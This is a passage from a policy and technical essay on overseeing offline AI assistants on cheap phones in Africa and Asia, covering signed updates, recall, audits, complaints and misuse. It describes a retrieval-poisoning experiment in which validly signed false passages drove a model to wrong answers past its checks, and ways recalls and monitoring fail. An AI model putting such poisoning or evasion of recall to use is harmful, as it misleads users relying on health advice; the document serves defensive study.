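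Many people already worry about this cost. Google surveyed about 2,000 consumers in each of several countries, and 60% of smartphone users in Kenya and 59% in Nigeria were "very concerned" about using mobile data for operating system updates, compared with 11% in Germany. *Security & Privacy Product Inclusion* (Kleidermacher, Arriaga and colleagues, 2024) also reports that Google's Android team has heard anecdotes of people delaying or cancelling security updates for this reason.

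Storage is another obstacle. Kleidermacher and colleagues note that an update can fail because a phone has no room to hold it during installation. The problem is larger for a model update, since the app should keep the old 2 GB file until it has checked the new one. An owner who has to delete family photos to make room may reasonably decide to keep the old model.

### How long cheap phones receive security updates

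A developer can correct its own app and model but depends on the phone's maker to fix Android. An attacker who takes over an outdated phone may be able to change the app's stored data or switch off its checks.

Published support periods for cheap phones vary a lot, and some makers give none. TECNO promises three years of security patches for a mid-range series in *CAMON 30 Series Guarantee a 3-year Android Updates Up to Android 16*. On its general security page, however, it offers monthly updates only for listed models and warns that support may differ by model and country. According to The Mobile Indian, the head of itel's Indian business couldn't say, when asked, how many new versions of Android two cheap phones would get.

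Some entry-level phones do get updates. Tecno's list of updated models in June 2025 included several, among them the Pop 8 and Spark Go 2024, though their patches were probably a month old (Tech-ish, 2025). In its *Product Security Update Period* statement for British buyers, realme pledges at least three years of security updates and gives an end date for each model, some as late as 2031. African regulators that approve handsets for sale could ask for the same kind of statement.

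The cheapest phones seem to do worst. For *Security Evaluation of Android Apps in Budget African Mobile Devices*, Diallo, Diop and colleagues (2025) bought seven Tecno, Infinix and itel phones that sell for under $100. All ran Android Go, a light version of Android for phones with 2 GB of memory or less. Android Go typically gets fewer updates and a shorter period of support, though Diallo and colleagues did not measure that period. They found that 33 of the 1,544 apps that came with the phones contained code for installing other software without asking the user. A phone maker could use such code to deliver an urgent fix, but an attacker who gained control of it could install malware.

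Buyers can also get less than three years of updates from a three-year promise if the period starts when the phone model launches. Someone who buys the phone a year after launch has two years left, and a relative who later inherits it may have none.

### How a phone checks a signed update

A signed update lets a device check who published a file and whether anyone has changed it since. Suppose a health ministry wants to send its clinics a pack of files with new dosing advice. It calculates a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each file. It lists the hashes in a short document called a manifest, along with a version number, an expiry date, the search model the pack needs and the name of the signing key. The ministry then signs the manifest with a private key, which it does not share with the clinics. Each clinic's device holds the matching public key, which can check a signature but can't create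 one.

When the pack arrives, the device takes these steps:

1. It looks up the key that the manifest names, and rejects the pack if the key is unknown or the ministry has revoked it, for example after a theft.
2. It checks the signature with that key. If the check fails, somebody else wrote the manifest or altered it after signing.
3. It recalculates the hash of each file and compares it with the manifest. Changing a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg would change the hash completely.
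4. It checks that the version number is higher than the installed one. Otherwise, someone could reinstall a genuine old pack that contains an error the ministry has since corrected.
5. It compares the expiry date with its own clock.
6. It checks that the pack works with the search model on the device, because an index built for a different one would return the wrong passages.

If the pack passes every check, the device starts using it and records the new version number.

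These checks work however the file reaches the phone. A health worker could download a signed model once for $1.54 and copy it to 50 phones by memory card, whereas 50 separate downloads would cost $77. Each phone would detect whether someone had altered its copy on the way. This may be the most useful feature of signed updates in places where people already pass files from hand to hand.

### Tests on a Raspberry Pi

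In October 2026 Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured how long these checks take on a Raspberry Pi 5. Verifying a pack of 950 passages from Wikipedia articles took about 4.5 milliseconds, while building its search index on the device took about 29 minutes. It therefore makes sense for a publisher to build the index once and for each device only to verify it. Checking a 2 GB model would take longer because the device has to read the whole file, but probably less than a minute or so.

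The researchers then tried nine kinds of bad update, first against a verifier that checked only signatures and hashes and then against one that made all six checks.

| Update | Signature and hashes only | All six checks |
|---|---|---|
| Older version | Accepted | Rejected |
| Current version, issued again | Accepted | Rejected |
| Expired pack | Accepted | Rejected |
| Pack for a different search model | Accepted | Rejected |
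| Signed with a revoked key | Accepted | Rejected |
| Signed with a revoked key but naming the current one | Accepted | Rejected |
| Signed with an unknown key | Rejected | Rejected |
| Altered passage | Rejected | Rejected |
| Index from a different build | Rejected | Rejected |

The simple verifier accepted six of the nine. The extra checks added almost no time, so developers have little excuse for leaving them out.

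These checks are easy to get wrong. The researchers' first version of the full verifier accepted a signature from any key it knew, then checked whether the key named in the manifest had been revoked. Someone with a stolen, revoked key could therefore sign a pack, name the current key in the manifest and have the pack accepted. The researchers found the mistake during their own review, fixed it and repeated the tests, but a small start-up might have missed it.

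The experiment also assumed that nobody could reset the stored version number and that a power failure could not interrupt an update. Both problems are likely in practice, because a factory reset could erase the number on a phone and many rural clinics lose power without warning.

### False advice with a valid signature

A signature proves who published a pack, but it can't prove that the pack's advice is true. To show this, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis chose 30 questions that their 3-billion-parameter model had answered correctly. For each question, they wrote five short passages that repeated the question and stated a wrong answer. They added these 150 passages to the pack and signed it with the proper key.

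The full verifier accepted the pack, and correct answers fell from 30 to zero. The model gave the planted answer to 14 questions, declined to answer 15 and gave some other answer to one. The search gave the model three passages for each question, and nearly all of them were false because the false passages resembled the questions more closely than genuine text did. Two further checks tested whether the retrieved passages supported the answer, but they caught only one of the 14 planted answers because the false passages did support them.

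The study tested only one family of models, on one device with 16 GB of memory, far more than a cheap phone has. All the questions were in English, so it doesn't show how the system would perform in Hausa or Bengali. The false passages made up about 14% of the final pack, and the study doesn't show how few would have been enough. The researchers work for a company that develops commercial software in this area, although they have released their code and data.

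The lesson about signatures doesn't depend on these details, and it applies to honest mistakes as well as attacks. If an official types 50 mg instead of 5 mg, the error will reach every clinic under the ministry's signature. The ministry should have a second clinician compare the new text with the old before anyone signs it, then run the complete set of dosing questions on the finished pack. It could also require two people's keys to sign a pack, so that neither a thief nor a careless official could publish one alone.

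### Recall without a connection

A cloud provider can withdraw a faulty model by shutting it down, but a developer whose model runs offline on phones has to equip the app in advance with a way to stop it.

The simplest method is an expiry date, after which the app stops loading the model or a document pack, even if no message reaches the phone. A licence also expires, but the developer can extend it. The app runs only while it holds a valid signed licence, and it gets a new one each month, for example, unless the developer has withdrawn the model. A licence can fit in one text message, which carries 140 bytes. A common type of digital signature takes 64 of these, leaving room for the new date and the identity of the phone and model. A farmer could therefore renew without buying any data.

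A kill list identifies the model versions that a developer has withdrawn. The app checks the list before it loads a model. If the list identifies each withdrawn file by a 32-byte fingerprint, 1,000 files would take only 32 KB, so the list could be sent with any other update, such as a weekly file of crop prices.

| Method | What has to reach the phone | What happens if nothing arrives |
|---|---|---|
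| Expiry date | Nothing | The model stops on that date, even if it is sound |
| Renewable licence | A new licence before the old one lapses | The model stops when the licence lapses, even if it is sound |
| Kill list | A list that names the faulty version | The faulty model keeps running |

Whoever controls these methods can also abuse them. A thief with the key to the kill list could shut down the assistant in every clinic at once, and a government could order a developer to withdraw an app it dislikes. Requiring two signatures would help against the thief but would do little against the government if both signers were in its country.

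### Should a health assistant expire?

Shorter licences stop a faulty model sooner. The assistant in the testing example gives its 10,000 users a total of 50 dangerous answers a day. If the developer stops renewing 90-day licences, and the time left on them is spread evenly between 0 and 90 days, the model will run for another 45 days on average and give 2,250 more dangerous answers. With 30-day licences, the total would be 750.

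But short licences also shut out people whose models work properly. With a 30-day licence, a phone that can reach the developer only every 35 days would lose its assistant for five days in each cycle. Its owner probably lives far from a clinic as well as from a mobile mast, so the gap would affect someone with very few alternatives. An assistant that never expires would stay available, but it might keep giving her the same wrong dose for as long as the phone lasts.

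Medical advice on a phone can sometimes remain available after its expiry date. Clinics already rely on printed wall charts, which stay readable after the ministry changes its policy, but the reader can see the year on the chart. A chatbot gives old advice as fluently as new, so an expired assistant should show the age of its information beside each answer.

Expiry rules should depend on how quickly the information changes and how much harm an old answer could do. First-aid advice for burns can stay available for years with a warning. The app can remove crop prices after a week with little harm. For medicine doses, it could warn the user as the expiry date approaches and, after it passes, show only the approved text, without letting the model rephrase it. The developer should reserve an immediate stop for a known and serious fault, and a kill list can limit that stop to the affected medicine.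 Separate rules seem better than one expiry date for the whole assistant, though they take more work to build and no one has shown how users would respond.

People can also bypass expiry by changing the phone's date. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis point out that an app can still use version numbers to reject older packs when the clock is unreliable, but can't use them to detect that someone is withholding a newer one. Clocks also go wrong by accident. A Raspberry Pi 5 needs a separate battery to keep time during a power cut, so an offline clinic computer without that battery may restart with an old date and accept an expired pack again. An app can limit the problem by storing the latest date it has seen and rejecting any earlier one. It can also treat the publication date in each signed update as the earliest possible current date. Neither method helps if no updates arrive and the clock stands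 still.

### Copies that no recall can reach

The app enforces expiry dates, licences and kill lists, so they have no effect when someone loads an open-weight model into different software. Encrypting the file inside the app wouldn't help much, because the original weights are available elsewhere. By 2025 Hugging Face held more than two million public models, many of them altered versions of others, according to Gomes's *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026).

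Gomes argues that restricting access without a supervised alternative pushes users towards channels that nobody can monitor. His evidence comes mainly from smuggled chips and office workers using forbidden chatbots, so it applies only loosely to village phones. But an assistant that keeps locking users out would give them a good reason to look for an unlocked copy. A developer can recall only the copies that people keep using in its app, which is another argument for mild expiry rules.

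He proposes moving control into the hardware, with chips that can prove what they are running. He recognises that existing devices would be a problem during the transition. That transition would be very long where old handsets stay in use for years.

### When users can't tell what changed

An update can also cause harm by changing an assistant that people have learned to use. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, examine cases where a system gives a new answer to an old question and its users can't tell why. People learn when to trust a system and where it tends to go wrong, but some of what they have learned may no longer be true after an update.

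Their main example is an imagined system that advises hospital doctors on stroke patients. The developer retrains it after the hospital upgrades its scanners, and its overall accuracy rises slightly. But it now recommends a transfer more often for some elderly patients, and its advice changes in borderline cases. Four days later, a doctor who doesn't know about the update follows a recommendation to keep monitoring a patient who needed a transfer. The developer can show that the system met its standards, and the hospital that it trained its staff, but nobody had told the doctor what had changed. New versions of tuberculosis X-ray software can cause the same problem.

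Telling users about every change would bury the important ones, and telling them nothing would leave them relying on old habits. Ferrario and Hatherley therefore propose a threshold. The developer measures several qualities of the system, such as its accuracy and its reliability for different groups, and combines the changes into one number:

notify users if Δ(m₀, mₜ) > ε

Here m₀ is the set of measurements at launch, mₜ is the set after the update, Δ is the distance between them and ε is the largest change that can pass without a notice. Suppose a Hausa health assistant gets 94% of doses right, refuses 88% of harmful requests and gives off-target answers to 12% of questions. After an update, the figures are 95%, 80% and 7%. Adding up the sizes of the changes gives Δ = 1 + 8 + 5 = 14 points. If ε is 10, the developer has to tell users, even though the assistant now gets more doses right and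 gives fewer off-target answers.

The formula can't determine where to set the threshold, or whether an 8-point fall in refusals matters more than a 5-point improvement in understanding. Ferrario and Hatherley leave both decisions to people who know how the system is used, and let developers give some measures more weight. They haven't tested the method with real users.

Offline phones would also need a different baseline. The formula always compares the new version with the one at launch, so a system that has changed a lot since launch would trigger a notice at every later update, even a trivial one. A phone that has been offline for months may also jump from version 3 to version 7. The developer should have the app compare the new version with the one it is replacing, which the app can do if each update includes the test scores of earlier versions.

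Ferrario and Hatherley mention, but don't pursue, the related problem of two copies of the same system behaving differently at the same time. This is usually brief in a cloud service but would be normal among offline phones. Two health workers in neighbouring villages could give a mother different doses because only one had been to town, where the phone could update. If each answer showed the date of its information, they could at least see which phone was out of date.

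A notice should tell the user what to do differently, in her language and aloud if she can't read. In the stroke example, a line on the screen warns that recommendations for patients over 75 may have changed. It is easy to explain what to do differently after a document update, since the app can report, for example, that the dose of a medicine has fallen from two tablets to one. After a change to the model's weights, the developer can report only the differences its tests found.

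One notice may not be enough, because 40% of smartphone users in Kenya and 73% in India share a phone with someone in their household, according to Kleidermacher and colleagues. If a son dismisses the notice, his mother will never see it. When a notice reports an important change about a medicine, the app should repeat it the next time anyone asks about that medicine.

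## Learning about harm without a stream of usage data

A developer can correct or recall a model only after someone has noticed a fault. The developer of an offline model has no user requests to search, so it has to learn about faults some other way.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) classifies twenty ways to govern AI while people are using it. Six monitor use, seven check that the evidence is trustworthy, and seven enforce limits. Ansari rates fifteen as having commercial foundations, meaning a major provider already runs the underlying technology, though not necessarily in a form a regulator could rely on. But the ratings are based on the cloud services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Ansari treats models on people's own machines as a gap in coverage, because they share no system through which anyone could monitor them.

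All six monitoring tools assume that a provider handles each request.

| Monitoring tool | Ready in the cloud? | What remains offline |
|---|---|---|
| Counting each customer's requests and text | Yes | A count that the app keeps itself |
| Counting hidden reasoning and reused text | Yes | A count that the app keeps itself |
| Tracking which region served a request | Yes | Nothing; the phone does the work |
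| Tying requests to a customer's account | Yes | Nothing, unless the app requires an account |
| Classifying the work from the model's internal activity | In two to three years | Nothing, unless the app records it |
| Measuring the power and cost of each request | No | Battery use, which reveals little about harm |

A few of the other fourteen tools still work for on-device AI. For example, a developer can publish test results, and an app can record which documents it used for an answer.

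### Logs kept on the phone

The closest replacement for a server log is a log that the app keeps on the phone and uploads later. HelpMum, a Nigerian maternal-health organisation, has built this into an Android assistant for mothers, caregivers and health workers. The app runs Google's Gemma 4 E2B model offline, stores conversations and technical records, and sends them when the phone reconnects (Okenla, John et al., 2026, *Offline-First Quantized AI*). In 46 of 47 checks, the server confirmed that the records had arrived. These were HelpMum's own tests, so they don't show how often a mother's phone would reconnect.

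HelpMum's work also shows why such records are valuable. It built the assistant's reference material from 36,636 records of conversations with its chat services, and clinicians then checked and filtered the records. Without them, a developer would have to guess what mothers ask.

Uploading text is cheap. A question and its answer take up roughly 1 KB, so someone who asks five questions a day produces about 150 KB a month, which costs about a hundredth of a US cent to send at Malawi's average data price. Reviewing the text takes more work, because 10,000 such users would produce 1.5 million exchanges a month. Software can pick out exchanges that mention a medicine, but people have to judge many of the answers, since automatic graders do badly in several African languages.

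If a clinic computer never connects to the internet, an auditor can copy its log during a visit. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis expect oversight of disconnected systems to depend more on records that someone can audit on site. These records need protection from tampering, because a worker who passed on a wrong dose may want to change the entry. The app can include in each entry the hash of the entry before it. If someone then alters Tuesday's entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in Wednesday's. A skilled person could recalculate every later hash, so the auditor should keep a copy of the latest hash from each visit.

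A log can reveal a wrong answer that the user never questioned, but not whether they acted on it, and it doesn't cover anyone who runs the model in other software. The deployer would normally run the log and could hide bad results, so a regulator should be able to inspect a sample directly.

### Counting harm without identifying users

When a developer only needs to know how common a problem is, it can use randomized response to find out without learning any one person's answer. Suppose the app asks, "Did you get worse after following this assistant's advice?" With probability 0.5 the phone sends the true answer, and otherwise it sends yes or no at random, so nobody who sees a yes can tell whether it is true.

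If π is the share of users who were harmed, the expected share of yes reports is:

λ = 0.5π + 0.25

The developer can therefore estimate π as 2λ − 0.5. If 1% of users were harmed, about 25.5% of reports will be yes. With n reports, the standard error of the estimate, which is its typical distance from the truth, is:

standard error = 2 × √(λ(1 − λ) ÷ n)

| Reports | Standard error with noise | Standard error if everyone reports truthfully |
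|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.87 percentage points | 0.10 points |
| 100,000 | 0.28 points | 0.03 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.09 points | 0.01 points |

With 10,000 reports, the margin of error is about plus or minus 1.7 points, so the developer couldn't tell a harm that affects 1% of users from one that affects nobody. With a million reports, the estimate would fall between about 0.8% and 1.2%. In this example, the developer needs about 77 times as many reports as it would without the noise to get the same precision.

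In return, a yes raises the chance that this user was harmed from 1% to only 2.9%. This protection weakens if the phone makes a new random choice each time it reports the same fact. Four yes reports in a row would raise the chance to 45%. The app should therefore make the random choice once and resend the same answer.

This method suits common problems in large deployments. If 12% of users often get off-target answers, 10,000 reports would be enough to estimate that share to within about 2 percentage points. The method is useless for a rare fatal error or for a language with 2,000 users, and it doesn't reveal which answer was wrong. Each report takes only a few bytes, so a developer or phone company could run it cheaply, but it would miss phones that never connect.

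### How many conversations an auditor must read

An independent auditor can visit clinics or schools and read a random sample of their logs. If a share p of conversations is harmful, the chance of reading n of them and finding no harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when n is about 3 ÷ p, so an auditor who finds no harm in that many conversations can be 95% confident that the rate is below p (the "rule of three" in statistics).

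| To show that the rate is below | Conversations to read without finding a harm | Cost at $0.20 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $60 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $6,000 |

The TukaBench researchers paid a native speaker $0.20 to grade one reply. Clinicians would cost much more. One clinician would need 100 hours to grade 3,000 conversations at two minutes each.

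Small reviews can look more reassuring than they are. Clinicians rated 150 of the HelpMum assistant's answers and accepted 147. Two of the others scored too low, and at least one reviewer flagged the third as a critical error. That is a good result, but with only 150 answers, the true rate of critical errors could still be about 3%. Doctors also wrote the questions, so they were not a random sample of what mothers ask.

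The rule of three assumes that the auditor recognises every harmful answer. An auditor who catches only 80% of them would have to read 3,750 conversations to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000. The rule also assumes that the conversations are independent, but those from one clinic tend to be alike, since the same nurse may type most of the questions. A standard correction gives the effective sample size:

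effective sample = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of conversations from each clinic, and ρ measures how alike conversations from the same clinic are. Even if ρ is only 0.01, 300 conversations from each of 10 clinics give about as much information as 750 independent ones, while 30 from each of 100 clinics give about as much as 2,300. The auditor should therefore read a few conversations at each of many clinics, although travel may then cost more than reading. The auditor should also choose the clinics, because a deployer would be tempted to offer its best ones.

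Ministries, donors and universities could pay for this work, and some auditors already have relevant experience. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes thirteen assessments of AI systems in Sub-Saharan Africa and Asia Pacific, carried out between 2022 and 2026 in partnership with a programme of GIZ, the German development agency. One of the systems was a weather and farming chatbot in Kenya. Thirteen assessments in about four years is a small number if thousands of clinics adopt offline assistants.

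An auditor on site can ask a nurse what happened to a patient, which someone reading uploaded logs in an office can't do. But site audits won't reach people who use a model privately at home.

### Complaints, and why few arrive

A complaint channel can reach private users and is cheap to offer in several forms. A voice line serves people who can't read. A short code, which opens a menu over the phone network, needs a signal but no mobile data, and monthly visits from a field worker need neither. Beside each answer, the app could show a brief reference that callers can read out to identify the model version and the saved exchange.

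Drug-safety schemes suggest that most people who are harmed will not complain. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, a study of a Ghanaian district, cites an analysis of 37 studies in 12 countries in which a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. According to *The contribution of Ghanaian patients to the reporting of adverse drug reactions*, Africa has 15% of the world's people but supplies less than 1% of the reports in the World Health Organization's database. Regulators rely on these reports when they decide whether to withdraw a medicine. *Adverse drug reactions reporting practice and associated factors*, a Nigerian study, concludes that Africa withdraws the fewest unsafe medicines because so few reactions are reported there.

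Making reporting easier helps only somewhat. *Adverse drug reaction reporting with the Med Safety app in Uganda* (Kiguba, Ndagije and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at 367 health facilities that treat people with HIV. Pharmacists trained staff at every facility to report drug reactions, but introduced a reporting app at only half of them. The facilities with the app sent 10.6 reports per 100,000 person-months, compared with 5.9 at the others. For serious reactions the figures were 4.0 and 3.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Over a median of more than three years, only 44% of all the facilities filed any report. Reports of serious reactions often left out when the reaction began or how it ended, which makes it hard to judge whether the medicine caused it.

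Those reporters were health workers with two hours of training, and they knew which medicine the patient had taken. A mother who followed advice from an AI on her phone last week may not connect it with her child's illness, so complaints about AI will probably be even less complete than their reports.

A few complaints can still be enough to reveal a fault. The assistant in the testing example gives 50 dangerous answers a day. If one in ten causes an injury that someone notices, and 6% of those injuries lead to a complaint, about 27 complaints will arrive in three months. That is too few to estimate a rate, but three complaints about the same medicine would be a good reason to check the dose the assistant recommends. *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* makes a similar point about medicines, where voluntary reports can reveal rare reactions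 that trials miss.

The complaints have to reach the same office for anyone to see the pattern. Ansari takes two lessons from other industries about who should run that office. In drug safety, a regulator can collect the reports itself, which helps when a company is reluctant to receive them. In aviation, reporting is separate from liability, and a similar rule would let a nurse admit that she followed a bad answer without fearing punishment. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) proposes adding AI incidents to India's telecoms rules, since India has no general AI law. That proposal concerns AI in telecoms, but phone companies could also carry a free complaint line for other uses of AI. A telecoms regulator can't judge a malaria dose, so it would have to pass such cases to the health ministry. Most of the cost would be staff who speak the callers'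 languages.

### Testing copies from local markets

When people copy a model from phone to phone and no organization deploys it, there may be no usage logs and no one to contact about problems. Inspectors can still visit markets and repair shops, buy phones that come with models installed, and copy the files that sellers offer. They can compare the files' fingerprints with those of published versions, then run any that don't match through the same local-language tests that developers should run before release.

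By the same rule of three, if an inspector collects 60 copies at random and finds none altered to stop refusing harmful requests, such copies probably make up less than 5% of those on offer. Grading costs about $240 per file in one language, so testing ten files would cost about $2,400, plus phones and travel. A consumer protection agency or a university could do the work.

These tests can find a dangerous model before anyone reports an injury, but they can't show how many people use the model or what those people ask it. They also miss files that friends exchange privately. There seems to be no published survey of this kind for language models, so its practical difficulties are still unknown.

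Shekar and colleagues built a system that can run similar tests on phones already in use. The server queues a set of questions, and the phone answers them with its own copy of the model and returns the results. None of the owner's conversations leave the phone. A developer could use this to discover that a faulty version is still running in a distant district, provided the phone sometimes connects. However, they have tried it on only one real phone, and the tests put a load on the owner's phone. A run of 180 questions warmed the battery from 33 to 43 °C.

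### What incident databases contain

Public databases of AI incidents hold very few African cases. The AI Incident Database's *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* puts the average African share from February 2020 to July 2026 at about 4.2% of that database's records and 1.3% of incidents in the monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Most of the African cases involved deepfakes, scams or fraud. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, count 1,460 incidents in the first database and 9,218 in the second, so the shares would correspond to very roughly 60 and 120 African cases.

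Some of these entries are not single incidents. For example, OECD's *AI Drives 55% of Cybercrime Across Africa* (2026) summarises an INTERPOL report on cybercrime across the continent. AI Incident Database's *AI policy stakeholders* is more typical. It covers South Africa's draft national AI policy, which reportedly cited at least six academic sources that did not exist. Neither entry is about an offline assistant. Coverage is also lopsided in a third database, AIAAIC, where three countries account for 60% of incidents, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025).

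Mengesha and colleagues explain the gap with six filters that a case must pass. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause and make a record that survives. The record then has to reach someone who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit the database's definition. If a child gets the wrong dose on an offline assistant's advice, the case could be lost at almost any of these points. The family may blame the illness, the only record may be on the phone, and no journalist may hear of it. If half the cases reaching each of the first five filters passed it, about 3% would remain.

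Slow harms are even less likely to be reported. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that growing emotional dependence on a chatbot rarely produces an event that anyone would report. Its sources also rely mainly on English-language reporting. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) argues more broadly that international safety work increasingly measures one category of risk and overlooks others.

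The law does little to make up for the missing usage data. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, only the European Union and California required reports of AI incidents, with New York to follow in 2027. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* recommends that the UN's telecommunications agency lead a common reporting system that includes poorer countries.

Even a complete list of incidents would not show how dangerous offline AI is, because the number of incidents also depends on how many people use it. Mengesha and colleagues suggest starting from a precise question, such as how many of the mothers using an offline assistant in one Nigerian state receive a wrong dose each month. News reports give at best a minimum for the number of wrong doses, and they do not include the number of users. A deployer could estimate the number of users from a simple count in its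 app. Until someone collects both figures, the small number of African cases is not evidence that offline assistants are safe.

### When monitoring becomes surveillance

A log of conversations can harm the people it is meant to protect. Ansari argues that monitoring individual queries is legally closer to intercepting communications than to financial reporting, and that the law on it is underdeveloped. In a country with weak data protection, questions about abortion, HIV or a protest could reach the police or an employer. Even a log that never leaves the phone is a risk when a family shares the phone. Poor users may also find it hard to refuse logging. For example, a woman whose only clinic uses the assistant can't easily go elsewhere.

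Supporters of monitoring can reply that without it, poor users get a less safe product, while richer users benefit when cloud providers find and fix faults. They can also cite Ansari's argument that countries with little computing power of their own can't control how companies train models, so the point of use may be the only place where they can govern AI. Both arguments are good reasons to look for harm, but neither shows that anyone has to collect private conversations. A government could also use its power over local AI against its critics.

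Methods that collect less data are better. Testing copies from the market collects nothing about users, randomized response reveals little about any one user, and a complaint contains only what the caller chooses to share. Full logs are easiest to justify in clinics and schools, where an institution is responsible for the advice. Even there, people should be able to refuse logging and still get help.

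Developers can also make logs safer by encrypting each entry with the auditor's public key. The phone can then add entries, but only the auditor's private key can open them, so a relative or thief who picks up the phone can't read the log. The app should delete entries after a fixed period, such as 90 days. Removing names offers limited protection, because a question about "my husband, the headmaster" may identify a woman to anyone from her village.

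None of this helps if a government can order the auditor to hand over the key. Where that is a realistic danger, a developer whose assistant answers questions about sexuality, abortion or politics should keep no log of conversations. The developer will then find some faults later, and a few users may be hurt by errors that a log would have revealed. That seems the smaller risk for these subjects, because the developer can still test the model without a log but can't undo the disclosure of users' names to the police.

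## Fraud and other misuse with models no one can switch off

An assistant that keeps no log protects the privacy of a woman who asks about abortion, but also that of someone who uses it to write scam messages. Unlike a mistake such as a wrong dose, which neither the developer nor the user wanted, misuse is deliberate harm by a user who will try to get round any safeguard.

Oversight should focus on the harm an offline model adds to what criminals could do anyway. Someone who wants to defraud a thousand people can already use a cloud chatbot, buy access to someone else's account or hire helpers. If an offline model only replaces one of these, taking it away would prevent very little harm.

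### What criminals already have

The clearest recent evidence that attackers use open models comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In November 2026, it reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks that use AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used software that directs an AI model to search for and exploit weaknesses. The NCSC attributed the low cost of the attacks largely to the wide availability of this software, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Attackers who lost their open models could still buy unauthorised access to companies' cloud models from these resellers.

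The NCSC also found that the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. So far, then, AI seems to have added harm by making attacks cheaper and more numerous. This is British evidence about attacks on organisations, so it may not apply to a scam against a farmer in Malawi.

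An open model doesn't have to run on the criminal's own device. Each way of getting help leaves a different person able to interfere.

| What the criminal uses | Who could interrupt it | What holds the criminal back |
|---|---|---|
| His own account with a cloud model | The provider | Refusals and a record of his requests |
| Resold cloud access | The provider, once it notices | Refusals and sudden loss of service |
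| An open model on a rented server | The hosting company, if it learns what he is doing | The cost of the server |
| An open model on a phone or laptop | Nobody from a distance | The model's quality and speed |
| Hired helpers | The police | Wages, and the risk that a helper talks |

### How far phone models trail the best

Open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's test score. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A closed model had reached its score 93 days earlier. For the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, the gap was 177 days.

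Other estimates of the gap are somewhat longer. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests with secret questions. Developers may be tuning open models to the public tests, so the larger figure could be more accurate.

None of these leading models will run on a phone. Kimi K3.1 Pro is in the 3-trillion-parameter class, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, so its weights would take about 1,500 GB at 4 bits per parameter. That is 375 times the memory of a 4 GB phone.

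Models that come closer to fitting are much weaker. One of the best, MiniCPM5 from the Chinese lab OpenBMB, has 15 billion parameters but uses only 2.77 billion for each token. It scores 11 on a general index of AI ability, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives the large model 55, though the two scores may come from slightly different versions of the index.

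Even MiniCPM5 is too big for a cheap phone, because the phone has to hold all 15 billion parameters in memory, and they take up about 7.5 GB at 4 bits each. Artificial Analysis' *Consumer Inference Systems* counts a model as small if it fits in 8 GB. Its phone tests use an iPhone 17 Pro and a Galaxy S26 Ultra, which have 12 GB each. MiniCPM5 also generates about 84,000 tokens for each task in the index. At the 21 to 31 tokens per second that Shekar and colleagues measured for a much smaller model, one task would take 45 to 67 minutes.

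A weak score on this index is only partly reassuring, because the index tests programming, office work and advanced science, and writing a scam message requires none of these. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) found that models small enough to run locally, with up to 20 billion active parameters, could answer 88.7% of ordinary single-turn queries. Most of those models need a good laptop rather than a phone, but the result suggests everyday writing doesn't require the best AI.

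Language is a bigger obstacle for criminals in many poor regions. Tunguz, an investor, estimates from one programming test that Google's Gemma 4 E4B, a model for phones, matches GPT-4o, a leading cloud model from 23 months earlier. But Gemma 4 E4B scored only 24 out of 100 for language quality in the AfriGuard tests of African languages. A scam it wrote in Hausa might well sound wrong to a Hausa speaker. This protection is accidental, and it is probably temporary because developers have good reasons to improve these models' Hausa.

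### Scam messages and cloned voices

Most African cases in the AI Incident Database are deepfakes and scams. These cases don't show how much harm local models have caused, because a message or recording rarely reveals where the model that made it was running. Unless investigators find the device or the provider's records, they can't tell from a report of an AI scam whether a local model was involved.

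A model can help a scam gang answer the people who reply to its messages, which takes most of the labor. If one helper can manage 40 conversations a day and a model that drafts replies raises this to 200, the gang needs a fifth as many helpers. A model could also let the gang cheat people in a language that none of its members speaks. It adds little to the opening message, because a Swahili speaker can write a convincing text about a blocked mobile money account in a few minutes and send it to 10,000 numbers.

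A cloud chatbot can write the same scam texts, usually in better Swahili. Scammers also need a signal to reach their victims, so they gain almost nothing from a model that works without one. For scammers, the main advantage of an offline model is that it has no account for a provider to close. Offline models probably add little harm in ordinary text scams.

Cloned voices are more worrying because few people could be hired to imitate a stranger's son well enough to convince his mother, while a voice model can copy him from a recording. A cloud company can ask for proof that the speaker has agreed and can investigate complaints, but it can't do either for a model on a laptop. Speech software is small enough for ordinary phones, and VoxNexus' offline system produces speech in Swahili, Hausa and Yorùbá. Speaking a language isn't the same as copying a particular person, but phone hardware is unlikely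 to prevent voice cloning for long.

The mother can protect herself by hanging up and calling her son's usual number. This works however good the copy of his voice is, but she has to know about the trick and stay calm. It also fails if a thief has taken over her son's number with a SIM swap.

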